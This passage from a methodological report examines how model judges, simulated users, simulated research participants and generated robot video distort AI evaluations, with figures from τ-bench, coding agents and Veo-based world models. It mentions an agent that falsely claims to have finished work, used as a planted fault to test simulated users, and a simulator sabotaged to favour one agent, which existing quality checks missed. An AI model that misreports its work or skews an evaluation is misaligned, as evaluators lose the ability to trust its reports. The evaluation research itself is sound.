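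Other results are less alarming. The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 against the tests. When the tests established an improvement, no judge confidently reported a decline. Six of the eight unconfirmed improvements were at least positive on the tests. There were 11 wrong decisions out of 60, fewer than the 20 or so that Li's simulations predict for an equally inaccurate judge with no differential error. Such a judge would shrink every gap and miss many real improvements. The bias towards stronger agents partly offset the shrinkage for these pairs, but a team could not count on that for the next one.

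The tests are imperfect too. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches, showing it the maintainers' fix but not the test results. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that failed but that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the patches that passed but that most judges had rejected. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests. Test errors probably don't explain the link between the judges' errors and the agents' capability, since GPT-5.5 didn't dispute stronger agents' failures more often, but no person has yet checked these patches.

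Correcting each new version's raw verdicts with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' J was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 on these pairs, so the correction multiplied both δ and the sampling noise by about three to five. In the simulations, noise alone raised the error by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 5.2. On the incomplete data for Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the judge.

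### A reversed comparison on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler's biology questions, on which J was as low as 0.09, produced a confident reversal. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
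| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from both | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The judges accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct answers but at least 97% of Qwen's. That alone lowers Gemma's score by roughly 17 points. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma then amplified the mistake, as the δ/J formula predicts.

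The PPI++ estimate put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and neither interval contains the true value. Both estimates use the same random sample of labelled questions, so an unlucky sample could explain why both intervals missed. The judges' task was also unusually hard, because they saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed.

On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied (a difference of 0.3 points), and the judges' J didn't differ significantly between them. Even so, the raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4 to 5 points and the borrowed correction put it behind by 6 to 9, with every interval excluding zero. Failing to find a difference in J therefore doesn't justify sharing a correction between systems. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference with its interval, as warning signs rather than as a test to pass.

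A comparison can also be accurate when both scores are badly wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, yet it estimated the gap between them at 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck. Mistral Large's J was below 0.2, so if it had erred equally on both models, it would have shown a gap of less than one point.

### Known sources of differential error

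By 2024, researchers had found that language models tended to rate their own outputs higher than those of other models. They had also found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers when quality was similar, and sometimes even when the longer answers were wrong, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts. Results from recent tests are more mixed.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. On hard questions, a judge that can't find the answer will also accept wrong answers from any model, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent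 judges. Before any controls, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored their own work about a point higher than others' work, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

The evidence that judges favor related models held up better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from smaller and larger models in those families. No judge saw its own answers. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others mostly reflected which family wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.95). That simpler measure had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not biased at all. With the answers held fixed, Yi's answers won 49.7% of the points from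 the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Every family did better with its own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the gap remained after controlling for quality, length and similarity of style. Much of this gap was associated with familiarity, since judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, word for word.

These were fairly old models, and Li's evidence on newer and more varied judges is weaker. Of 14 comparisons between a judge's verdicts on its own family and on others, three were significant, and in one of those the judge was harsher on its own family. Choosing a judge unrelated to the systems under test is an easy precaution, but it doesn't address the link to capability, which appeared in all three of Li's main judges.

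The direction of length bias now varies between models. A 2026 paper also called *Judging the Judges* padded answers without improving them. Three judges favoured the padded versions, while Claude slightly favoured the originals. All of them preferred a complete answer to one cut short, so they weren't judging on length alone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested models that score answers during training. An older one, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. A standard penalty for long answers could therefore make the error worse in models that already favour concise ones.

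Apparent detail can mislead judges in the same way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a dataset where the more informative-looking answer was usually correct. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative-looking answer was correct only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to barely above chance. Such a judge will favour whichever system writes in more detail.

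The clearest case of style reversing a result comes from Li's second dataset, customer-service conversations from τ-bench. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the final state of the database, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The written policy says that an agent shouldn't use a tool and message the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about once every two successful conversations. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge was told to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. The judge was arguably right about the policy, but it was a poor substitute for the database check because the evaluator had defined the target badly.

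A plausible source of judge error can also turn out not to matter. Li suspected that an agent's confident closing message would persuade judges to accept bad patches, and tested this by adding the message to randomly chosen prompts. The share of failed patches accepted changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, with no significant effect for any judge. These results support Dorner and colleagues' view that listing and correcting every bias one by one is infeasible, so teams do better to measure the total error on each system directly.

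### Labelling both systems on the same tasks

That requires labels from every system in the comparison. The most efficient way to collect them is to draw tasks at random and get the reference measurement for both versions on each one. For each labelled task, the team subtracts the old version's result from the new version's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The team then applies PPI++ to these differences, using the differences in the judge's verdicts as the readout. The estimate is unbiased no matter how much the judge's errors differ between the two versions.

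Pairing requires fewer labels because two versions both succeed or both fail on many of the same tasks, and those outcomes cancel when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the versions succeed about 60% of the time, differ in outcome on 25% of tasks, and have success rates five percentage points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the team needs about 780 tasks, or 1,560 labels. With separate tasks for each version, it would need about 3,000 labels.

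The judge adds much less. Once shared successes and failures have cancelled, it helps only if it can tell the versions apart on the remaining tasks. Li derives how this limits the savings. If the judge errs equally on both versions and their results are about equally variable, then

gain for the difference = gain for one score × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

Here the gain is the proportion by which the judge increases the effective number of labels, r is the correlation between the two versions' true results across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If the judge makes 100 labels as informative as 160 for a single score, the gain is 60%. With r at 0.6 and rₑ at 0.2, the gain for the difference between the two versions' scores is only 30%.

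The gains were even smaller on the coding agents. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the 95% interval for the difference by 5%, from 14.9 points using the tests alone to 14.2. Ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8 points. Intervals from the judge alone contained the true difference only 80% of the time, compared with 94% for PPI++. With only 20 labelled tasks, the PPI++ figure fell to 89.5%, so Li suggests labelling at least 40. On web agents, where the judges were better, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

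Combining judges does not replace these labels. On the customer-service conversations, the four judges' biases partly cancelled, but the combined verdict was close to the reference only when it required three judges to accept a conversation. The judges shared a bias on the coding agents, where a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for a single judge.

When two systems perform similarly, the judge is mainly useful for deciding which comparisons are worth labeling. Even labeling every task may not show which system is better. If it takes 780 tasks to reliably detect a five-point difference in performance on future tasks, a benchmark of 300 is too small.

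### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Labelling becomes expensive when a team compares dozens of prompts or models. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a cheaper check on whether one system's labels can serve for another:

1. Label a sample from a base system and learn what reference score to expect for each judge score. The prediction can also take account of the answer's length.
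2. For each other system, label 50 to 200 answers and calculate the average gap between the actual and the predicted reference scores.
3. If the gap is not significantly different from zero, reuse the calibration. Otherwise, recalibrate with the new system's labels or don't report an absolute score for it.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the base system. The calibration held for a rerun of the same model, a version with a different system prompt and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to give unhelpful answers, overrating it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version still came last, so the error didn't change the ranking. In a separate test on code, the calibration also failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs. The reference scores on the Arena prompts came from GPT-5, so that test doesn't show that the calibration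 would hold against human ratings.

A judge can pass this test despite a large bias. With the pharmacists' judge, 100 labels would give the average gap a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the test would miss a bias of 7.5 points about half the time. A bias that large could reverse most comparisons between successive versions. The test can also miss errors that cancel out across groups of questions. It is suited to a first pass over many candidates, where it can expose a system that the judge scores very inaccurately. For the two or three finalists, the team should use the labels it collected for the test to correct each system's score directly.

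## Replacing people with simulated users, raters and participants

An expert can check a model judge by grading the same answer. A simulated user is harder to check because it produces half of the conversation. If it gives the agent an order number too early, everything the agent does afterwards may change, and correcting the verdict can't undo that. A real person given the same task will have a different conversation with the agent, so a team can compare the results for each task but not the individual messages.

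### Where the error enters

The instructions for a simulated customer in τ-bench can include a personality as well as a goal. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The original instructions add that the customer is detail-oriented. The agent doesn't see these instructions and has to find out what it needs by talking to the customer. The result therefore depends on how the simulated customer behaves, even though no judge is involved.

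*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares a person and GPT-4o playing the same customer, who wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, gave a refund method without being asked and thanked the agent. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

In the study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's messages were also more cooperative and patient. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of them, compared with 15% of people's. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o wrote an apology and a request for help finding the right one.

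Simulated users also give unreliable feedback. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a customer asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, GPT-5.1 rated how human-like the agent seemed after the conversation, using a three-step scale, and its ratings averaged more than a full step above people's. Training may help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, on 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing, trained simulators' ratings followed people's more closely than those of models that were only prompted.

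### Two comparisons with people

*Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many published differences between agents are smaller than this 8.9-point gap.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent never succeeded in five runs with a simulated user to those where it always did. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

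| Participants | Success rate with people | Average gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The last column averages the size of the gap at each difficulty level, ignoring its direction. Simulation can therefore match the overall rate for speakers of Standard American English and still be off by an average of 13 points per level. The fit was worst for speakers of African American and Indian English. But each group had only about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show a gap of roughly five points by chance, and differences of two or three points between countries mean little.

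The difference between the two American groups is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated success rate of 50% was therefore about right for the first group but almost 11 points too high for the second. All the participants in one group were White and all those in the other were Black, so the study can't establish how much of the difference comes from language.

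Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with real ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of the failures with real customers. Real customers were usually at fault when their conversations failed, for instance because they misunderstood something or completed only part of the task. A team that studied only simulated failures would miss many cases where its agent needs to help a confused customer.

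*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and all 165 retail and airline tasks. The customers were played by 451 people in the United States, who together completed each task three times, and by 31 models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people that combined behaviour, task results and ratings, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

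The human figure also has weaknesses. Participants in both studies were paid to play a customer and had no real order to return. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a model also screened out conversations in which people had played the role badly, which probably removed some of the carelessness that real customers show. Of the conversations that the database check marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. They may have missed wrong changes to an order, but the check may also have rejected acceptable solutions.

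### Whether simulation makes tasks easier

Both studies found that agents do better on average with simulated customers than with people, but they disagree about hard tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes simulation as an "easy mode", while *Lost in Simulation* reports that it makes moderate tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. In that study, the agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

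The result for the hardest tasks is weak evidence because of how the researchers chose those tasks. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. Agents will therefore tend to do better the next time they attempt tasks picked for five failures, whoever plays the customer. When the researchers added a sentence telling the simulator to be less polite and reran everything, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

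Chance doesn't explain the result for moderate tasks as easily. The average success rate across all retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks selected for a 60% success rate should, if anything, have done slightly better on a second try. Simulation most likely makes typical tasks easier, but its effect on the hardest ones is unknown. Sorting the tasks by difficulty with one set of simulated runs and measuring the gap with another would help settle this.

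A simulated user that lowers an assistant's success rate isn't necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that assistants perform substantially worse with user models trained on real conversations, exposing weaknesses that don't appear with cooperative simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that four specialised user models also brought success below the rate with human users, but attributes this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent.

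Better prompts don't reliably fix the problem either. The same researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the simulated success rates also moved further from the human ones.

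### Reactions and rankings

A simulator that added ten points to every agent's success rate would still rank the agents correctly. Neither study can test whether simulated users preserve rankings, because each had people talk to only one agent. To rank agents correctly, simulated users have to react to differences between agents as people do, and they can fail at this even if their average behaviour looks realistic.

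Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, separated the two properties. Huang took real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had simulators write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message pushed back:

| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
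| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as people, but it did react to being challenged. Luna's overall rate was closer to people's, but it pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed, and reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if the assistant's position was correct and 49% if it was incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. In one conversation, Luna played a user who had made a mistaken argument about black holes, and corrected the argument after the assistant endorsed it. A test that used Luna to measure whether assistants give in to social pressure would therefore apply most of the pressure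 when the assistant is wrong and should give in. The exact rates are uncertain because language models labelled all of these conversations and Huang ran the Claude simulators on only 200 of them.

Zhou and colleagues replayed 351 real work sessions with six simulators and nine agents, then compared the agents' ranking by simulated users' satisfaction with their ranking by real users' satisfaction. The best simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order (a Kendall correlation of 0.67). Another, based on Claude Sonnet 5, ordered 26 pairs correctly, although its behaviour was closer to real users' both on average and in individual sessions. The difference of four pairs is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a more lifelike simulator ranks agents better. A single model labelled the satisfaction of both real and simulated users, so any errors it made on both could have affected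 the agreement between the rankings.

The researchers also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways to test existing quality checks. Three published sets of checks each detected five or six of the faults. All three missed a simulator instructed to favour a particular agent, which is the fault most likely to corrupt a ranking. The researchers' own checks detected all ten, but they had designed those checks in response to these gaps.

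### Simulated research participants

Social scientists also use language models to replace participants in experiments. A researcher describes a person and what that person would see in the experiment, then asks the model how the person would answer. Repeating this for every participant produces a simulated dataset.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulates the participants in an experiment where 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models answered for each participant, and the researchers analysed the simulated ratings exactly as they had the real ones.

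| Source of ratings | Extra credit for headlines from one's own side, in points | Variation explained by the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 16.8% |

The labels moved ratings in the right direction with all three models, but the size of the effect and its variation across groups were unreliable. Political affiliation changed the effect of the labels about four times as much in Gemma's data as in people's, and more than five times as much in Llama's. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on most measures, so the failures were mainly in the two small models. Part of Llama's very large effect may come from the settings. The models gave their single most likely answer each time, which probably made their ratings less varied than people's, so the labels would explain a larger share of the variation.

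*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, is a much larger comparison with more favourable results. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants from nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond, and the researchers compared its answers across conditions to predict 469 effects. A working-paper version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, uses a slightly different set of effects and reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. Its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so it wasn't simply recalling results from its training data.

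This is stronger evidence than a single experiment about headlines, and it supports using simulated participants to choose which treatments to try on people first. It is also compatible with the errors that Hoq and Weninger found. If the true effects of three treatments are 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times the true effect. A high correlation across 70 different experiments also does not guarantee that the model can distinguish two similar treatments within one of them.

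Simulated participants are still weakest at reproducing variation between groups. Hoq and Weninger cite replications of dozens of psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor. It also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. Training on human data improves the simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In new studies, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training.

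### Combining simulated raters with real ones

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider full replacement unreliable and study ways to use model predictions alongside human data instead. PPI is one of these, but it needs a random sample of the people the claim is about. Raters are rarely such a sample. Paid online raters tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and some skip disturbing material.

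*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2026) corrects for this with *persona ratings*, which a language model produces when told to rate as a person of a certain age, sex or background. Suppose half of a health chatbot's users are under 40 and half are over 60, but 80 of its 100 raters are under 40 and only 20 are over 60. Younger people consider 80% of the answers safe, and older people 50%. The true average for the users is therefore 65%, but the raters' average is 74%. The persona ratings are 85% for younger people and 70% for older people, which gives an average of 77.5% for the users.

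The persona ratings are therefore 5 points too high for younger people and 20 points too high for older people. PPI would subtract the average error among the raters, which is 8 points because most of them are young, and arrive at 69.5%. The *doubly robust* estimate weights the errors to match the users:

estimate = mean predicted rating for the users + weighted mean of (real − predicted rating) among the raters

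Each younger rater counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 of a person, and each older rater as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 people. The weighted error is 12.5 points, and the estimate is 65%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the predictions are right. Here the weights were right but the predictions were wrong. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero in each group, so wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

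Guerdan and colleagues train one model to predict real ratings from the persona ratings, the rater's characteristics and the content, and another to estimate the weights, which also allow for raters who drop out. They tested the method on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, after deliberately making the raters and conversations unrepresentative. The method's 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 40% for an improved version of PPI, 1% for PPI++ and zero for the plain average of the persona ratings. In most of these tests, the persona ratings were real ratings with artificial errors added. When GPT-5 generated the persona ratings, their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.43, but the method still did clearly better than the improved PPI.

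The method assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. If older online raters are more comfortable with technology than the chatbot's older users, the estimate will be wrong, and evaluators won't be able to detect the error from the data.

### Checks before using simulated people

Two inexpensive tests come first. The team should repeat the evaluation with simulators from different developers, and it should plant faults, such as an agent that claims to have finished work it hasn't done, to find out whether the simulated user objects. Failing either test is a reason to stop. Passing both doesn't establish anything about real people, which takes a comparison suited to the claim:

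| Claim | Check | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: a change helps | Simulate past changes that people have already tested, including some that had no effect | Wrong signs, or clear simulated effects where people showed none |
| Ranking: one agent is better than another | Have people try several agents on the same tasks | Pairs of agents in the wrong order |
| Absolute rate: the agent succeeds 64% of the time | Have people from the intended population do a random sample of the tasks | A gap larger than the tolerable error |
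| Subgroup: the agent works equally well for older users | Repeat the check of the absolute rate within each group | Too large a gap in any group, even if the average is right |

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) provides a ready-made check on direction for simulated research participants. It rebuilds published experiments, runs them on these participants and compares the results one hypothesis at a time.

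The checks lower in the table need many more people. Estimating a success rate near 60% to within five points takes about 370 conversations with different people, and claims about subgroups need that many in every group. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds.

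A team that can't recruit enough people from a group shouldn't make up the shortfall by telling the simulator to act as a member. *Lost in Simulation* tried this by giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a home city. The average gap between simulated and real participants shrank by 7.9 points for Indians, barely changed for Nigerians and grew by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

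## Replacing robot trials with generated video

A world model generates everything a robot policy sees after the first camera images. The policy chooses a short stretch of motion, for instance one second, and the world model generates video of the result. The policy treats these frames as if they came from the cameras and chooses its next motion. When the time runs out, a person or a vision-language model watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

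Model output can replace direct measurement at two points in this loop. Generated video replaces the real robot trial, and a vision-language model replaces the person who would judge the video.

Errors in the video grow because the world model generates new frames from its own earlier ones. In training it continues clips of real frames, but in an evaluation it soon has only generated frames to continue. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. A policy that receives such frames may make movements it would never make with the real bowl. More training on real frames doesn't prepare a model for flawed ones, so Bardhan and colleagues trained theirs on continuations of its own videos. People preferred the results 80% of the time.

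The scorer adds its own errors. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 48 real robot episodes. It accepted all 24 successes but also six of the 24 failures, for a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.75. Even with perfect video, a scorer with these error rates would report a 40% success rate for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

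Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, trained a scorer that matched human ratings exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one level on 99.2%. They call this near-perfect agreement, which is too generous. Their scale gives 3 or 2 to a video with the same outcome as the real trial and 1 or 0 to a video with the wrong outcome, depending on how realistic it looks. A scorer that is off by one level can therefore mistake a wrong prediction for a right one, or the reverse.

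A team can separate errors made by the vision-language model that scores the videos from errors made by the world model that generates them. When the vision-language model scores recordings of real trials, any mistakes are its own. The team can also have people score the generated videos, in which case most of the remaining error comes from the world model.

### Correlation and mean maximum rank violation

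To validate a world model, evaluators run the same policies in the model and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. They usually report the correlation between predicted and real rates.

Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which weights ranking mistakes by how much they matter. For each policy, evaluators find all the others that the world model places on the wrong side of it, and record the largest real gap in success rate among those pairs. A policy with no such pair gets zero. The MMRV is the average over all the policies. Here are three imaginary world models tested on three policies:

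| | Real rate | World model X | World model Y | World model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy B | 70% | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| Policy C | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

World model Y ranks A and B in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points. A and B each get 0.10 and C gets zero, so Y's MMRV, the average of the three, is 0.07. World model Z swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is three times as high.

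World model X scores perfectly on both measures even though all its success rates are 30 points too low, so neither measure can support a claim about a policy's absolute success rate. MMRV is also uninformative when the policies' real success rates are close. If they all lie within five points of each other, even a completely reversed ranking can't score worse than 0.05.

### The Gemini Robotics Team's study

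*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views at once from the current images and the robot's planned poses. It tested eight checkpoints (saved versions) of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes varied in the position of the objects, the clutter around them and the backdrop. The instructions included rephrased, misspelled and translated versions, as well as more and less specific ones. People scored each eight-second generated episode as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

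In these familiar scenes, the world model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them.

The team then tested unfamiliar scenes. An image generator edited the overhead photograph to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo 2 produced matching views for the other three cameras. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the checkpoints in them.

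For the strongest checkpoint, the world model predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The order in the real trials was broadly the same, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, although the predicted rates were again too low. An MMRV above zero means that at least one pair of changes was in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.86 across only four kinds of change could easily be chance. Across the five checkpoints, the predictions tracked real performance well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, every checkpoint did so badly that there was little difference between them to predict. The videos did suggest why they failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest checkpoint reached for a more familiar banana.

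For its safety tests, the team generated scenes in which the danger depends on what the robot does. Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded any scene without a hazard, and any whose risk was clear from the image or the instruction alone. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour.

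A world model doesn't need to be as accurate for finding accidents as it does for ranking policies. Evaluators can check a generated accident by re-creating the scene with props, so a false alarm only wastes some time. But they have no reason to check a video that looks safe, so they won't notice a hazard it fails to show. The team gives examples but doesn't report what share of generated accidents also happened in reality, or what share of real accidents the videos missed. Its method can therefore find dangers but can't establish that a policy is safe.

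The team acknowledges several limitations. The world model handles contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Such faults may explain the low success rates, since an episode in which the target object melts or vanishes will usually count as a failure. Eight seconds is also short compared with tasks in the RoboChallenge benchmark, which often take more than half a minute, according to *ProWorld*. Human scoring limits how many videos a team can evaluate, and generating them is still slow.

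### Failed grasps that look successful

Other world models make policies look better than they are. Their training videos mostly show successful demonstrations, with few missed grasps or slipping objects. When a policy's gripper misses an object, the generated video may still show the gripper lifting it.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to avoid this. They shifted the end points of recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, then generated videos of the results. They had no real recordings to compare these with, but people can see faults such as a floating object, so they trained a scoring model on human reports of visible faults and used its scores to improve the world model. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with implausible contact between robot and object fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

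They also compared the finished model with an older one, Ctrl-World, on 240 episodes from four policies:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Successes shown as successes (of 96) | 83 | 85 |
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Predicted success rate (actual: 40%) | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Mean error by policy, task and setting | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right because its 12 invented successes nearly cancel its 11 missed ones. As with a judge, that balance depends on the policy's true success rate. With the same error rates, DreamTrue would report about 16% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time and about 81% for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

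This test is weaker evidence about real robots than the Veo study. Its reference was a physics simulator, RoboTwin, and DreamTrue's training data included videos from it. The world models also replayed movements that the policies had already made in the simulator, so no policy had to react to a generated frame. The test doesn't show what would happen in the full loop, where policies choose actions from generated frames and one false frame can affect every later action and frame.

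*ProWorld* reports a similar pattern on real robots, using 12 combinations of policy and task. The line fitted to its world model's predictions gave about 26% for a real success rate of 10% before the model trained on failures, and about 19% afterwards. The correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so a team that looked at correlation alone would have missed most of the improvement. Two other world models had correlations of just 0.33 and 0.67 on the same combinations.

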